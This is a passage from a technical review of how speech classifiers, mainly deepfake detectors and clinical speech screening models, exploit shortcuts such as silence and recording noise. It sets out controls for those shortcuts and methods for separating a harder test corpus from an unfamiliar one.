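| Recordings | Whole recording | Participant's speech | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, noise removed and volume equalised | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
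| ADReSS | 80.7% | not tested | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | not tested | 61.3% |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |
| Mandarin, noise removed and volume equalised | 80.7% | 74.8% | 58.8% |

On the original Pitt recordings, silence gave the highest accuracy, but removing the noise lowered that accuracy by 36 points. Noise removal hardly changed the Mandarin results, so it probably didn't destroy real signs of the disease. The background sound in the original Pitt recordings must have differed between patients and healthy volunteers, although Liu and colleagues could not determine why.

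They also trained a model on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech, giving each interviewer the label of the person being interviewed. The accuracy was 83.1% on Pitt and 64.1% on the Mandarin corpus. Interviewers may speak more slowly or prompt more often when someone is impaired, so accuracy slightly above chance need not be suspicious, but the Pitt result is much harder to explain this way. The Mandarin result is close to the 59% that a model would get by labelling everyone healthy, if the test recordings have the same proportion of healthy participants as the corpus.

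#### Five more clinical corpora

In September 2026, Jouaiti and Ma checked whether the problem also occurs in corpora other than Pitt. They trained the same kind of classifier on the first second of each recording, on the full recording, and on the non-speech parts joined together, each with and without noise removal. They used three sets of input features and held out about a fifth of the speakers for testing.

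The table gives their results with wav2vec 2.0 features. The score is a weighted F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores weighted by class size. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so for that corpus the classifier predicted where each recording was made, such as a clinic or University College London.

| Corpus and task | Speakers | First second | Full | Silence | First second, denoised | Full, denoised | Silence, denoised |
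|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, dysarthria | 15 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ (extended), depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Neurovoz, Parkinson's | 112 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's | 37 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| UCLASS, recording site | 128 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

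TORGO looks the most suspicious. Silence scored higher than the full recording with all three feature sets, and the first second alone scored 0.75 to 0.87, although 85% of the files contain no speech in it. The most important features concerned loudness, which depends on the distance to the microphone. But silence still scored 0.92 after Jouaiti and Ma equalised the loudness, so there must be another cue as well. However, TORGO has only 15 speakers, so the test set has about three people, and one unusual voice could change these scores a lot.

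The identical scores for DAIC-WOZ are weaker evidence than they seem, because the classifier may have learned little from any of the inputs, including the speech. Only 24% of the participants are depressed, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would get a weighted F1 of about 0.66. The scores on the raw audio range from 0.66 to 0.75 across the three feature sets.

MDVR-KCL doesn't fit the pattern. On raw audio, silence scored 0.46 to 0.59 and full recordings 0.74 to 0.87, as one would hope. But with the largest feature set, removing the noise raised the silence score from 0.52 to 0.87 and lowered the full score from 0.87 to 0.73. Noise removal may leave different residues in the two groups, or the changes may be due to chance, since there were only about seven test speakers.

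The Neurovoz corpus used the same equipment and recording conditions for everyone. Silence alone still scored 0.65 to 0.71, close to the full recordings. After noise removal, silence scored only 0.48 to 0.62, while the full recordings scored about the same as before. The first second is a poor control for this corpus because 90% of the files contain speech by then.

UCLASS shows how easily a classifier can recognise a recording site from silence, which matters whenever a study records its patients and volunteers in different places. It can't show whether a classifier is using a shortcut to a diagnosis.

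The audit was not designed to find which cue is responsible, and it split each corpus only once. Such results would be much easier to interpret if studies repeated the split many times and reported an interval over speakers, along with the score from always giving the same answer.

### Removing the cue from training, test or both

The controls so far leave out the speech. An evaluator can also keep the speech and remove the suspected cue from the training recordings, the test recordings, both or neither, which gives four error rates.

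Elabid and Arar used this design to test silence at the ends of files. They kept the WavLM Base encoder fixed and trained a small classifier on the output of each of its 12 layers, summarising that output over time in two ways. All their training recordings came from ASVspoof 2019. The table gives the EERs for layer 4.

| Training audio | ASVspoof 2019, untrimmed | ASVspoof 2019, trimmed | In-the-Wild, untrimmed | In-the-Wild, trimmed |
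|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | 1.48% | 7.75% | 18.26% | 17.63% |
| Trimmed | 5.37% | 5.99% | 16.93% | 15.08% |

On ASVspoof 2019, trimming only the test audio raised the error of the detector trained on untrimmed audio by 6.3 points. That alone doesn't prove that the detector relied on silence, because it had not been trained on files that start abruptly, and that unfamiliarity might explain the increase.

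A detector trained on trimmed audio helps separate these explanations. If unfamiliarity were the whole problem, it should do about as well on trimmed tests as the original detector did on untrimmed ones. Its error was 5.99%, compared with the original's 1.48%. Retraining therefore recovered 1.8 of the 6.3 points of error added by trimming the test files, and the other 4.5 points are roughly what silence had contributed to the benchmark score. The retrained detector also had nearly the same error whether or not the test files had silence.

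The pattern held at every layer. Trimming only the test audio raised the EER by 6.3 to 19.9 points for detectors trained on untrimmed audio, with the smallest increase at layer 4 and the largest at layer 1. For detectors trained on trimmed audio, the increase was 0.1 to 4.1 points.

Silence can also distort comparisons between systems. Layer 1 had an EER of 3.15% and ranked sixth of the 12 layers with untrimmed audio throughout, but its EER rose to 15.97% and it ranked last with trimmed audio throughout. Comparing layers on untrimmed files therefore partly measures how well each one uses silence.

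The effect also varied between synthesisers, and an average over all the fakes hides these differences. For A10, trimming raised the EER from about 3–4.5% to 20–29%. According to earlier work that Elabid and Arar cite, A10 uses a model whose output lacks silence at the ends. A17, a voice conversion system, became slightly easier to detect after trimming.

On In-the-Wild, trimming only the test audio changed the EER of detectors trained on untrimmed audio by at most 1.1 points at any layer. The ASVspoof results show that the detectors do use silence, but an evaluator who ran only this test could miss that. One likely reason for the small change is that the procedure removed little audio, a median of 0.01 seconds from the genuine files and 0.35 seconds from the fakes.

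On In-the-Wild, the effect of training on trimmed audio depended on the layer. At layers 6, 8 and 9, it lowered the error on untrimmed test files by 2.5 to 5.4 points. At layers 3 to 5, the clear gain came from also trimming the test files, which lowered the error by a further 1.9 to 3.6 points. The error at layers 11 and 12 hardly changed. Elabid and Arar made 24 comparisons without adjusting for their number, and the corpus has few speakers, so some of these differences between layers may be due to chance.

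A complete detector could depend heavily on silence. In 2021, Müller and colleagues trained a recurrent network on untrimmed ASVspoof 2019 files, and its EER rose from 7.4% to 35.3% when they trimmed silence from the test files only.

### Planting a cue

Removing silence tests only for a cue that somebody already suspects. In *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures* (2023), Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues instead tested how readily a detector learns a cue that they added themselves. They altered the recordings of only one class and retrained the detector.

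In some runs, the altered class was the same in training and test, so the cue pointed to the correct class. In others, the genuine recordings were altered in training and the fakes in the test, or the reverse, so the cue pointed to the wrong class. The table gives EERs on ASVspoof 2019 for a Gaussian mixture model, an older statistical detector whose EER on the original data was 7.92%.

| Alteration | Genuine in training and test | Fakes in training and test | Genuine in training, fakes in test | Fakes in training, genuine in test |
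|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.00% | 0.00% | 99.99% | 97.85% |
| White noise | 0.00% | 0.01% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| Zeros in the pauses | 2.40% | 0.57% | 81.67% | 90.53% |
| μ-law coding (as on telephone lines) | 0.41% | 0.38% | 78.79% | 82.02% |
| Different loudness | 7.61% | 7.83% | 8.44% | 9.00% |

With white noise, the detector's EER was near 0% or near 100%, depending on where the noise was. An EER near 100% means the detector ranked nearly every fake as more genuine than nearly every genuine recording, whereas noise that only hid useful information would push the EER towards 50%. Changes in loudness hardly mattered, probably because each file received a random loudness from a wide range, so loudness did not clearly mark one class.

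These results measure how much noise or MP3 artefacts that correlate with the label would harm this detector if a future corpus contained them. They don't imply that ASVspoof 2019 contains such artefacts.

Planted cues can still mislead newer detectors, though less easily. In a later extension of this work, Sahidullah and colleagues tested AASIST, a neural detector, trained with randomly added distortions. When the planted cue pointed to the wrong answer, its EER was about 2% for μ-law coding and 36% for MP3 compression, but over 99% for white noise.

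#### Altering only the test recordings

Sahidullah and colleagues also tried a version that needs no retraining, in which they altered only one class of the test data. The mixture model's EER fell to 1.8% when they put zeros in the pauses of the fakes, and rose to 87% when they did the same to the genuine recordings. The model had evidently learned from the original corpus to treat empty pauses as a mark of a fake. AASIST showed no such effect, with an EER below 2% in both cases.

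Rubio and colleagues use a similar test to distinguish a shortcut from ordinary distribution shift. They count a cue as a shortcut only if it differs between the classes in the training corpus and the detector's output changes when the evaluator alters it without disturbing the traces left by the synthesiser. Silence suits this test well because most traces of synthesis lie in the speech. Results are harder to interpret when noise is added to the whole recording, because it may also hide those traces.

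Adding four seconds of silence or noise to the beginning or end of the fakes made the detection cost of one detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 45 to 67 times as high, although it started from a very low value of 0.004. Detection cost is a weighted sum of the detector's two kinds of error. Background noise throughout the fakes raised it at most about sixfold. Anyone repeating this test should check the length of the detector's input, because if the software keeps only the first four seconds of a file, four seconds of silence at the beginning will push out nearly all the speech.

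#### A regression model of the scores

An EER doesn't reveal how far a cue moves the scores. Both studies of planted cues therefore fit a regression to the individual scores, after standardising them:

score = μ + d × y + β_g × Δ_g + β_f × Δ_f + ε

Here y is 1 for a genuine recording and 0 for a fake, d is the average gap between the classes, and ε is the residual. Δ_g is 1 if the test recording was treated differently from the genuine training recordings and 0 if it was treated the same. Δ_f is the same comparison with the fake training recordings.

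Suppose researchers add noise to the genuine recordings in both training and test. A genuine test recording then resembles the genuine training data (Δ_g = 0) and differs from the fake training data (Δ_f = 1), so its expected score is μ + d + β_f. A fake test recording has the opposite values, so its expected score is μ + β_g. The gap between the two is d + β_f − β_g. If the test noise is on the fakes instead, with training unchanged, the gap becomes d + β_g − β_f.

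For the mixture model with white noise, the fitted values were d = 0.120, β_f = 0.533 and β_g = −0.533, so the gap is 1.19 standard deviations when the noise helps and −0.95 when it misleads. For loudness, d was 0.806 and the β values were ±0.002, so the gap hardly changes.

The model fits the data roughly. It also implies that the untouched detector separates the classes by only 0.12 standard deviations, far too little for an EER of 7.92%. The β values are useful for ranking cues by influence, but I wouldn't use the model to predict scores.

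#### Cues that nobody can plant

Some recording conditions cannot be added afterwards, such as whether two clips come from the same video. For these, Sahidullah and colleagues used the variation already in a corpus. They tested an ECAPA-TDNN speaker verifier on VoxCeleb1, using only impostor pairs of the same gender and country. Its EER was 0.39% when both clips of a same-speaker pair came from the same video and 2.63% when they came from different videos.

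In the regression, the similarity score rose by 0.171 when two clips came from the same recording and by 0.534 when they came from the same speaker. Shared gender and shared country each added about 0.01. Clips from one recording share a mood and a topic as well as a room and a microphone, so the effect isn't purely acoustic. Standard VoxCeleb trial lists contain some same-recording pairs, which an evaluator can leave out.

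Sahidullah and colleagues applied the same approach to silence. For each file, they calculated how much more typical its share of non-speech was of genuine training files than of fake ones, and added that number to the regression. Genuine test recordings scored higher when their share of non-speech was more typical of genuine speech, as one would expect if silence served as a shortcut. But for fakes the relation was reversed, which simple reliance on silence doesn't explain.

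### Silence as a symptom or a trace of synthesis

Silence is sometimes legitimate evidence. People with Alzheimer's disease may pause longer while they search for a word, and a screening model that measures pauses is then measuring a real symptom.

The Pitt result holds up against this objection. Joining the silent pieces hides most of the information about pause length, though the number of joins in 35 seconds still reveals some of it. The Mandarin recordings had joins too, and silence was of no use there. Removing noise does not change pause length, yet it cut the accuracy on Pitt silence from 98.9% to 63.1%, so the model must have relied mostly on the sound in the pauses.

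An evaluator who wants to keep pauses as evidence can give one classifier only the pause lengths and another only background sound of a fixed duration. Pause length may still depend on the corpus, as the share of silence did in the dementia study by Lu and colleagues.

For deepfakes, the corresponding argument is that silence may contain traces of the synthesiser. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) explains that some synthesisers output exact zeros in silent stretches, while genuine recordings keep the faint sound of the room. Müller and colleagues accept that a detector may legitimately use the character of the silence, but they object to detectors using its length, which differs between genuine and fake speech because of how the data were prepared. They recommend distributing silence evenly between the two.

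I think that is right but incomplete, because exact zeros are a fragile cue too. A calling app that mutes the gaps between words would put zeros into genuine speech, and zeros in genuine pauses drove the mixture model's EER to 87%. A faker could also cover the zeros in a minute with a recording of an empty room. A forensic examiner might still want to know that a file contains exact zeros, but the detector's scores with and without that cue should appear side by side.

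### Imperfect trimming and shorter clips

Software that separates speech from silence can mistake either one for the other. In the clinical audit, Jouaiti and Ma set a strict threshold for calling something speech and relaxed it only if the software found no speech. Their "silence" may therefore contain breaths, faint words or the ends of syllables, especially from people whose illness weakens the voice. Listening to a sample of the silent parts, or running a recogniser on them, would show how much speech remains. The comparison corpora in the Pitt study provide a partial check, because speech left in the silence should have helped the model on the Mandarin recordings too.

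Trimming can also leave silence behind. A click or breath at the start of a file stops the trimming, so the pause after it remains. Elabid and Arar trimmed at the mildest threshold, measured the silence that was left and trained their simple classifier on it. Its EER was 33% to 36%, so the cue was weaker but still present.

A stricter trimming threshold removes more of the cue but starts to cut speech. On In-the-Wild, trimming the test files at the two stricter thresholds raised the error of detectors trained on untrimmed audio by 0.3 to 3.7 points at layers 3 to 5, whereas mild trimming lowered it slightly. The evaluator should test at least two thresholds and check whether the conclusion holds at each.

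Trimming also shortens clips, which makes them harder to classify, and in ASVspoof 2019 it shortens the genuine files much more than the fakes. But lost length doesn't seem to explain the extra errors, because it should also have hurt the detector trained on trimmed audio. At layer 4, trimming the test files raised that detector's error by only 0.6 points, compared with 6.3 for the detector trained on untrimmed audio. The simplest way to control for length in a new test is to cut equally long stretches of speech from the trimmed and untrimmed versions of each file.

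### When the second corpus has the same artefact

Testing on a second corpus does not replace these controls, because the second corpus may contain the same artefact. Müller and colleagues applied their classifier, trained only on the length of leading silence in ASVspoof 2019, to two ASVspoof 2021 test sets and obtained EERs of 19.9% and 17.4%. A detector that relied entirely on silence would thus have seemed to generalise.

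Adding a corpus to the training data may not help either. The ASVspoof 5 organisers trimmed the silence and equalised the energy in their evaluation recordings, but not in their training recordings. When Rubio and colleagues added those training recordings to ASVspoof 2019, genuine and fake files differed more in their silence than before. They found this by comparing the distributions of eleven acoustic properties between the two classes, which an evaluator can do before training a model.

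*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) is a more systematic study, but of text models, which answer questions by copying a phrase from a passage. These models may take shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase because it is near words from the question. The researchers measured how much accuracy each model lost on questions where a known shortcut doesn't work, and ranked the models by that loss. They then ranked the same models by accuracy on five outside datasets and compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

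| Dataset used for ranking | Agreement with the ranking by shortcut reliance |
|---|---|
| NewsQA (outside) | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (in-domain) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA (outside) | 0.25 |
| Natural Questions (outside) | 0.09 |

Two of the outside datasets were much worse guides than an ordinary in-domain test. New models trained on each outside dataset also relied on the same shortcuts. The one trained on TriviaQA lost about five times as much accuracy as the one trained on SQuAD. Yet TriviaQA was among the best test sets for exposing shortcuts, so a dataset that is poor for training can still be good for testing. Speech corpora may behave differently, but the silence in ASVspoof is the same kind of problem.

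A better outside test deliberately breaks the link between the artefact and the label. Kovalev and Manocha (2026), in *SEAM*, built one for a system that detects whether a job candidate is reading from a script. Their scripted training speech came from audiobooks and spoken Wikipedia articles, and their spontaneous speech came from podcasts and other internet recordings, so a model could do well by treating clean sound as a sign of a script.

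Their outside test has 720 interview clips of four types:

| | Clean recording | Mixed rooms and microphones |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 149 | 187 |
| Spontaneous | 161 | 223 |

They also used two defences in training. They mixed breathing, room sound and microphone noise into the clips, and they took each clip from within a single recording because joins between recordings were likely to be more common in the spontaneous speech. The table gives the AUC with and without these defences.

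| Training | Held-out recordings from the training corpora | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Both defences | 0.929 | 0.899 |
| Added noise only | 0.933 | 0.867 |
| No joins only | 0.949 | 0.752 |
| Neither defence | 0.956 | 0.732 |

The version that scored best on the training corpora scored worst on interviews. It would probably also have scored best on a second corpus of clean audiobooks and noisy conversations.

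These comparisons used short training runs, and part of the benefit may come from better handling of noisy interviews. Training with added noise can improve that even in a model that never took clean sound as a sign of a script. To check, an evaluator could use the four types of clip to score only the clean spontaneous clips against the scripted clips with mixed conditions. A model that treats clean sound as a sign of a script would rank many of those pairs backwards and could fall below an AUC of 0.5, whereas a model that only handles noise poorly should stay above it.

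## Telling a harder test from an unfamiliar one

A detector may make more errors on a new corpus because the recordings are harder for any detector, for instance because the fakes are better or the clips are shorter. Or the recordings may be no harder, but unlike the ones it trained on. Training on similar recordings would fix only the second problem, so a developer needs to know which it is. *Harder or Different?* (Müller, Evans and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from image recognition that splits a drop in performance into these two parts.

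### Splitting a loss in two

The method needs three error rates. If A is the old corpus and B is the new one, E(A→B) is the EER of a detector trained on A and tested on B. E(A→A) is the in-domain error, and E(B→B) is the error of a reference model with the same design, trained on B.

loss = E(A→B) − E(A→A)

hardness gap = E(B→B) − E(A→A)

difference gap = E(A→B) − E(B→B)

The two gaps add up to the loss because E(B→B) cancels out. Suppose a detector has an EER of 2% on its own corpus and 30% on a new one, and a reference model gets 5% there. The loss is 28 points, of which 3 come from hardness and 25 from difference. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite signs, but its tables count losses as positive, as here.)

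Müller and colleagues used ASVspoof 2019 as corpus A and trained each of four detectors five times. LCNN is a small convolutional network, and RawNet2 works on the raw waveform. The other two use the pretrained encoders of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. They trimmed the silence from the ends of every file so that the detectors could not use the length of the silence as a shortcut.

In the first experiment, corpus B was the same corpus with each clip cut from eight seconds to a randomly chosen quarter-second segment. The table gives results in equal error rate (EER) points.

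| Detector | Loss | Hardness gap | Difference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 33.4 | 30.4 | 3.0 |
| LCNN | 17.7 | 13.4 | 4.2 |
| With wav2vec 2.0 | 23.1 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| With Whisper | 25.1 | 8.4 | 16.6 |

Training RawNet2 on quarter-second clips would recover only 3 of the 33 points it lost, while the same training would recover about two-thirds of the Whisper-based detector's loss. The hardness gaps of the four detectors range from 8 to 30 points, even though all four received equally short clips. The hardness gap therefore measures how hard the clips are for a particular network, and a better network may shrink it. This agrees with the earlier finding that RawNet2 gets much less out of half a second of speech than AASIST does.

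Results were very different on another corpus. The ASVspoof 2021 telephone set contains fakes from the same synthesisers as the 2019 corpus, sent through real telephone and internet-call systems. The 2021 deepfake set adds fakes from two voice conversion contests, some stored with lossy compression.

| Detector | Telephone set: hardness | Telephone set: difference | Deepfake set: hardness | Deepfake set: difference | In-the-Wild: hardness | In-the-Wild: difference |
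|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | −0.6 | 15.9 | −2.2 | 20.3 | −6.4 | 47.0 |
| LCNN | 7.2 | 13.4 | 1.7 | 25.0 | −1.5 | 79.7 |
| With wav2vec 2.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 0.1 | 14.0 | 0.1 | 30.2 |
| With Whisper | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 15.1 | −0.5 | 31.9 |

Nearly all of the loss comes from the test data being different rather than harder. RawNet2 lost 40.6 points on In-the-Wild, but its hardness gap there is negative, meaning the reference model did better on In-the-Wild than the original detector did on ASVspoof 2019. The hardness gap has a standard deviation of about 7 points over the five runs, so the true gap could well be zero.

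Losses from a harder test and losses from an unfamiliar one call for different remedies. For RawNet2 on very short clips, the best hope is to collect more speech per decision or use a network that extracts more from little speech. Neither would help much on In-the-Wild, where the detectors need training data that resemble the new recordings. Müller and colleagues conclude that larger networks may not solve the problem. They contrast their results with an image-recognition study that used the same method and attributed about 10 of 15 lost points of accuracy to hardness.

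#### Scores that rank the classes in reverse

LCNN's EER rose by 78.2 points on In-the-Wild, so it must have been at least 78% there, much worse than guessing. Reversing the sign of every score would have lowered it to about 20%.

The detector had evidently learned a cue that separates the two classes in In-the-Wild, but in the opposite direction. Silence at the ends of files reverses direction between these two corpora, as described earlier, but the researchers had trimmed it here, so the cue must have been something else.

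A small labelled sample from the new source is enough to reveal such a reversal, but flipping the scores would be a poor fix because the loss varied by about 15 points between training runs, and the same cue might predict the correct label again on a third corpus.

### When the reference model misleads

The reference model is the method's weak point. It needs labelled training data from the new source, which detector users often lack. Even when they have it, the result depends on what the reference model learned.

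If corpus B has its own artefact, the reference model can use it and score too well. The loss stays the same, but part of it moves from the hardness gap to the difference gap. In the invented example above, suppose the reference model would get 12% using only the voices, but a hum in the genuine recordings brings this down to 5%. The hardness gap is then 3 points when it should be 10.

A social media corpus shows how this could happen. For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 28 hours of real and fake speech by 180 public figures, in 14 languages, from seven platforms. Fakes make up 86% of the clips from Douyin but only 8% of those from YouTube. The formula for the corpus-only AUC gives 0.75 when applied to platforms instead of corpora. A reference model trained on part of this collection could reach that score by recognising each platform's audio compression.

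The split within each corpus also matters. Müller and colleagues divided the whole of ASVspoof 2019 80/20 instead of using its official split, which reserves some synthesisers for evaluation. Their test fakes therefore came from synthesisers that the detectors had trained on, and probably from familiar speakers too. That makes both in-domain errors low, and when both are close to zero, the hardness gap must be too.

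Perfect scores are especially uninformative. The detectors in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reached a mean AUC of 1.0000 on held-out speakers, but all the fakes came from the same five variants. The paper treats the figure as the ceiling of its own test procedure and does not claim that the detectors generalise. To get a meaningful hardness gap, an evaluator should hold out both speakers and synthesisers within the new corpus.

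A reference model's error can also be too high. If the new corpus is small, a model trained on it alone will be weak, and the method will overestimate the test's difficulty by counting errors that more training data would have removed.

#### Repeated clips

The detectors with wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper need inputs of a minimum length, so in the quarter-second experiment the researchers repeated each clip until it was long enough. This creates a join four times a second. Continuous speech has no such joins, so a detector trained on it has had no exposure to them. The reference model was trained on repeated clips, so it could learn to handle the joins.

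Those two detectors have the largest difference gaps, 11.2 and 16.6 points, compared with 3.0 and 4.2 for the two that took the short clips as they were. The repetition and the pretrained encoders may each account for some of the extra gap, but the experiment can't separate their effects. One control would be to train the original detector on clips with repeated pieces, which would make the joins familiar without shortening the speech.

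### Cross-corpus results since 2024

Detectors trained only on ASVspoof 2019 still perform much worse on other corpora. In *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*, Ali, Adupa and colleagues (2026) compared 20 encoders by keeping each one fixed and training the same simple classifier on its output. In *Characterizing Frozen SSL Encoders and Backends for Cross-Domain Speech Deepfake Detection*, Hurt, O'Donnell and colleagues (2026) trained each of their systems three times. Their encoders include XEUS, which its developers pretrained on speech in 4,057 languages. The table gives EERs for some of these detectors and for one that Li and colleagues tested.

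| Detector | Study | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | A further corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R, fixed | Ali and colleagues | 2.0% | 20.1% | 45.4% (Deepfake-Eval-2024) |
| XEUS, fixed | Hurt and colleagues | 2.1% | 34.0% | 16.7% (ASVspoof 5) |
| XLSR-53, fine-tuned | Hurt and colleagues | 2.5% | 24.4% | 27.8% (ASVspoof 5) |
| XLS-R with AASIST | Li and colleagues | 0.15% | 7.3% | 49.4% (ML-ITW) |

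Training a detector to ignore who is speaking did not close the gap either. In *Dual-Granularity Orthogonal Disentanglement for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained a network to separate speaker identity from traces of synthesis. Its EER was 1.35% on ASVspoof 2019 and 21.58% on In-the-Wild.

None of these four studies trained a reference model on the new corpora, so nobody can directly separate the losses caused by difficulty from those caused by unfamiliarity. But a good result from any outside detector puts a limit on how hard a test can be. Li and colleagues trained the same XLS-R and AASIST combination on eight different corpora, changing nothing else. Its EER on In-the-Wild ranged from 2.6% after training on SpeechFake, a large multilingual collection, to 48.0% after training on FSW, which comes from Chinese platforms. The 2.6% result means In-the-Wild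 can't be very hard for that design, so the large losses on it must come mostly from how it differs from the training data. This supports the 2024 result without a reference model.

The same reasoning does not settle whether ML-ITW is hard or just unlike all eight training corpora. The best of the eight versions, trained on SpoofCeleb, had an EER of 27.7%, and the others ranged from 32.9% to 49.4%. Some of the difficulty could come from wrong labels, because the researchers also labelled a clip fake when its content clearly clashed with the speaker's known views. They checked such clips against verified speeches and dropped doubtful ones, but any wrong labels that remain cause errors no detector can avoid, which count as hardness.

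Averages over ML-ITW also hide languages on which a detector ranks real and fake clips in reverse. One detector had an overall EER of 40.5%, which looks close to guessing. Its EER was 80.4% on French, 66.3% on Spanish and 1.4% on Hebrew. AASIST got 16.4% on the same French clips. These languages have few clips, so the exact figures are unreliable, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain an EER of 80%, since guessing would give about 50%.

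#### Detectors trained on many corpora

If a corpus is difficult mainly because it differs from the training data, training on a wider range of recordings should help, and on some corpora it does. In *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) further trained existing self-supervised encoders to tell natural speech from speech with artificial traces. They used 56,000 hours of genuine speech and 18,000 hours of synthesised, converted, restored or compressed speech in over a hundred languages. The largest model, XLS-R-2B, had an EER of 1.23% on In-the-Wild, which was not in the training data.

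In a second evaluation, Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues (2026) ran three of these models on samples of 1,000 clips using *DetectZoo*, their toolkit for detecting AI-generated text, images and audio. XLS-R-2B again had an EER of 1.2% on In-the-Wild, but the three models had EERs of 7.2% to 11.8% on FoR, another English corpus.

DetectZoo reports an EER of 8.8% for XLS-R-2B on FoR, but Ge and colleagues originally found 1.2% to 2.6% on two versions of the corpus. With a sample of 1,000 clips, chance would shift an error of that size by perhaps 2.5 points, so a different version of the corpus or different preprocessing more likely explains the gap. The figures for FoR are therefore weak evidence that these models fail on other corpora.

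The evidence from Deepfake-Eval-2024 is much stronger. This corpus contains clips that circulated in 2024, in more than 50 languages and often with complex background sound. All of Ge and colleagues' models did badly on it, with EERs of 26% to 48%.

They also fine-tuned several models on its training part, which allows a rough split of the loss. Take XLS-R-1B, the second-largest version of XLS-R. Its EER was 1.35% on In-the-Wild, which can stand in for the in-domain error although it was itself an outside test, and 26.76% on Deepfake-Eval-2024. The loss is 25.4 points. There are two candidates for the reference model, both tested on four-second segments:

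| Reference model | Its EER | Hardness gap | Difference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised encoder, fine-tuned on Deepfake-Eval-2024 only | 19.95% | 18.6 | 6.8 |
| Same, but trained first on the 74,000 hours | 11.85% | 10.5 | 14.9 |

The first reference model fits the original definition because it used no other deepfake data. The loss looks mostly like hardness with the first model and mostly like difference with the second, so the split evidently depends as much on the reference model as on the corpus. The stronger reference model is the better guide to how well a detector could do.

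Even the lower hardness gap, 10.5 points, is far above the near-zero values from 2024, so Deepfake-Eval-2024 seems harder as well as different. Part of the difficulty comes from cutting it into short segments, some of which contain little speech. With 50-second segments, the second reference model's error fell to 8.3%.

#### Which test is harder depends on the detector

Which of two corpora is harder can depend on the encoder. In *Improving Out-of-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection via Layer Selection and Fusion*, Serrano, Duroselle and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the output of six fixed encoders, using only the ASVspoof 5 training data. They tested them on In-the-Wild and on MLAAD, a multilingual corpus of synthetic speech. The table gives EERs for two of the encoders, each at its best layer.

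| Encoder | MLAAD | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| BEATs (pretrained on general audio) | 4.1% | 42.0% |
| WavLM Large (pretrained on speech) | 10.5% | 6.0% |

MLAAD is by far the easier test for BEATs but the harder one for WavLM Large. The researchers chose each layer using the outside corpora, so the errors are somewhat optimistic, but that can't explain a difference of this size.

The table for the ASVspoof 2019 detectors has a similar reversal, with XEUS doing better than the fine-tuned XLSR-53 on ASVspoof 5 but worse on In-the-Wild. Developers should therefore measure the gaps for their own detector, because another detector's gaps may not apply.

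The gaps can also vary greatly between training runs. Hurt and colleagues trained a classifier on the fixed XLSR-53 encoder three times, changing only the random starting point, and got in-domain EERs of 10.4%, 14.0% and 41.0%.

### Checks that need less data

A developer who has only a few labelled recordings from a new source can still check whether they differ much from the original data. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) describes a simple way to do this with image classifiers, using a new test set built for a well-known image collection. The researchers added half of the new set, 1,010 images, to the training data and tested on the other half. Accuracy was 85.1% and 85.4% in two attempts, compared with 84.9% without the extra images, so the new images were apparently not very different from the originals.

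A large improvement would show that unfamiliar data caused much of the loss. A small improvement wouldn't rule this out, because a thousand examples may be too few to change a model trained on tens of thousands.

Another approach needs labelled test recordings but no retraining. *TwinD* (2026), a study of fake faces, splits a loss by class. It measures how much comes from the new genuine images and how much from the new fakes, by swapping one class at a time. The same calculation works for speech. Suppose a detector has these AUCs (the numbers are invented):

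| | Fakes from old corpus | Fakes from new corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine speech from old corpus | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Genuine speech from new corpus | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Replacing the genuine speech lowers the AUC by 0.19 with the old fakes and by 0.25 with the new ones, an average of 0.22. Replacing the fakes lowers it by 0.04 with the old genuine speech and by 0.10 with the new, an average of 0.07. The two averages add up to the whole loss of 0.29, so about three-quarters of it comes from the new genuine speech. The developer should therefore collect more varied genuine recordings before looking for newer synthesisers.

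This split narrows down what data to collect, which is often the next decision, but it doesn't show whether a test is harder or just unfamiliar. Noisy genuine recordings, for example, may be hard for every detector or only unfamiliar to this one.

### Dataset Concealment

Developers usually have several labelled corpora and want to train one model on all of them, which leaves no outside corpus to test it on. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Unseen but Not Unknown*, propose a procedure for this situation called Dataset Concealment. They developed it for models that predict the average rating listeners would give a recording's speech quality.

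The procedure trains the same kind of model in three ways. With N corpora, the developer trains:

1. N individual models, each on a single corpus.
2. One global model, on all N corpora together.
3. N concealed models, each on all the corpora but one.

Each corpus has a held-out test part, and three models are relevant to it: the individual model for that corpus, the global model, and the concealed model that never trained on it. Pieper and Voran score each by how closely its predictions correlate with the listeners' ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. Writing the three correlations as ρ_I, ρ_G and ρ_C:

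versatility gap = ρ_I − ρ_G

concealment gap = ρ_G − ρ_C

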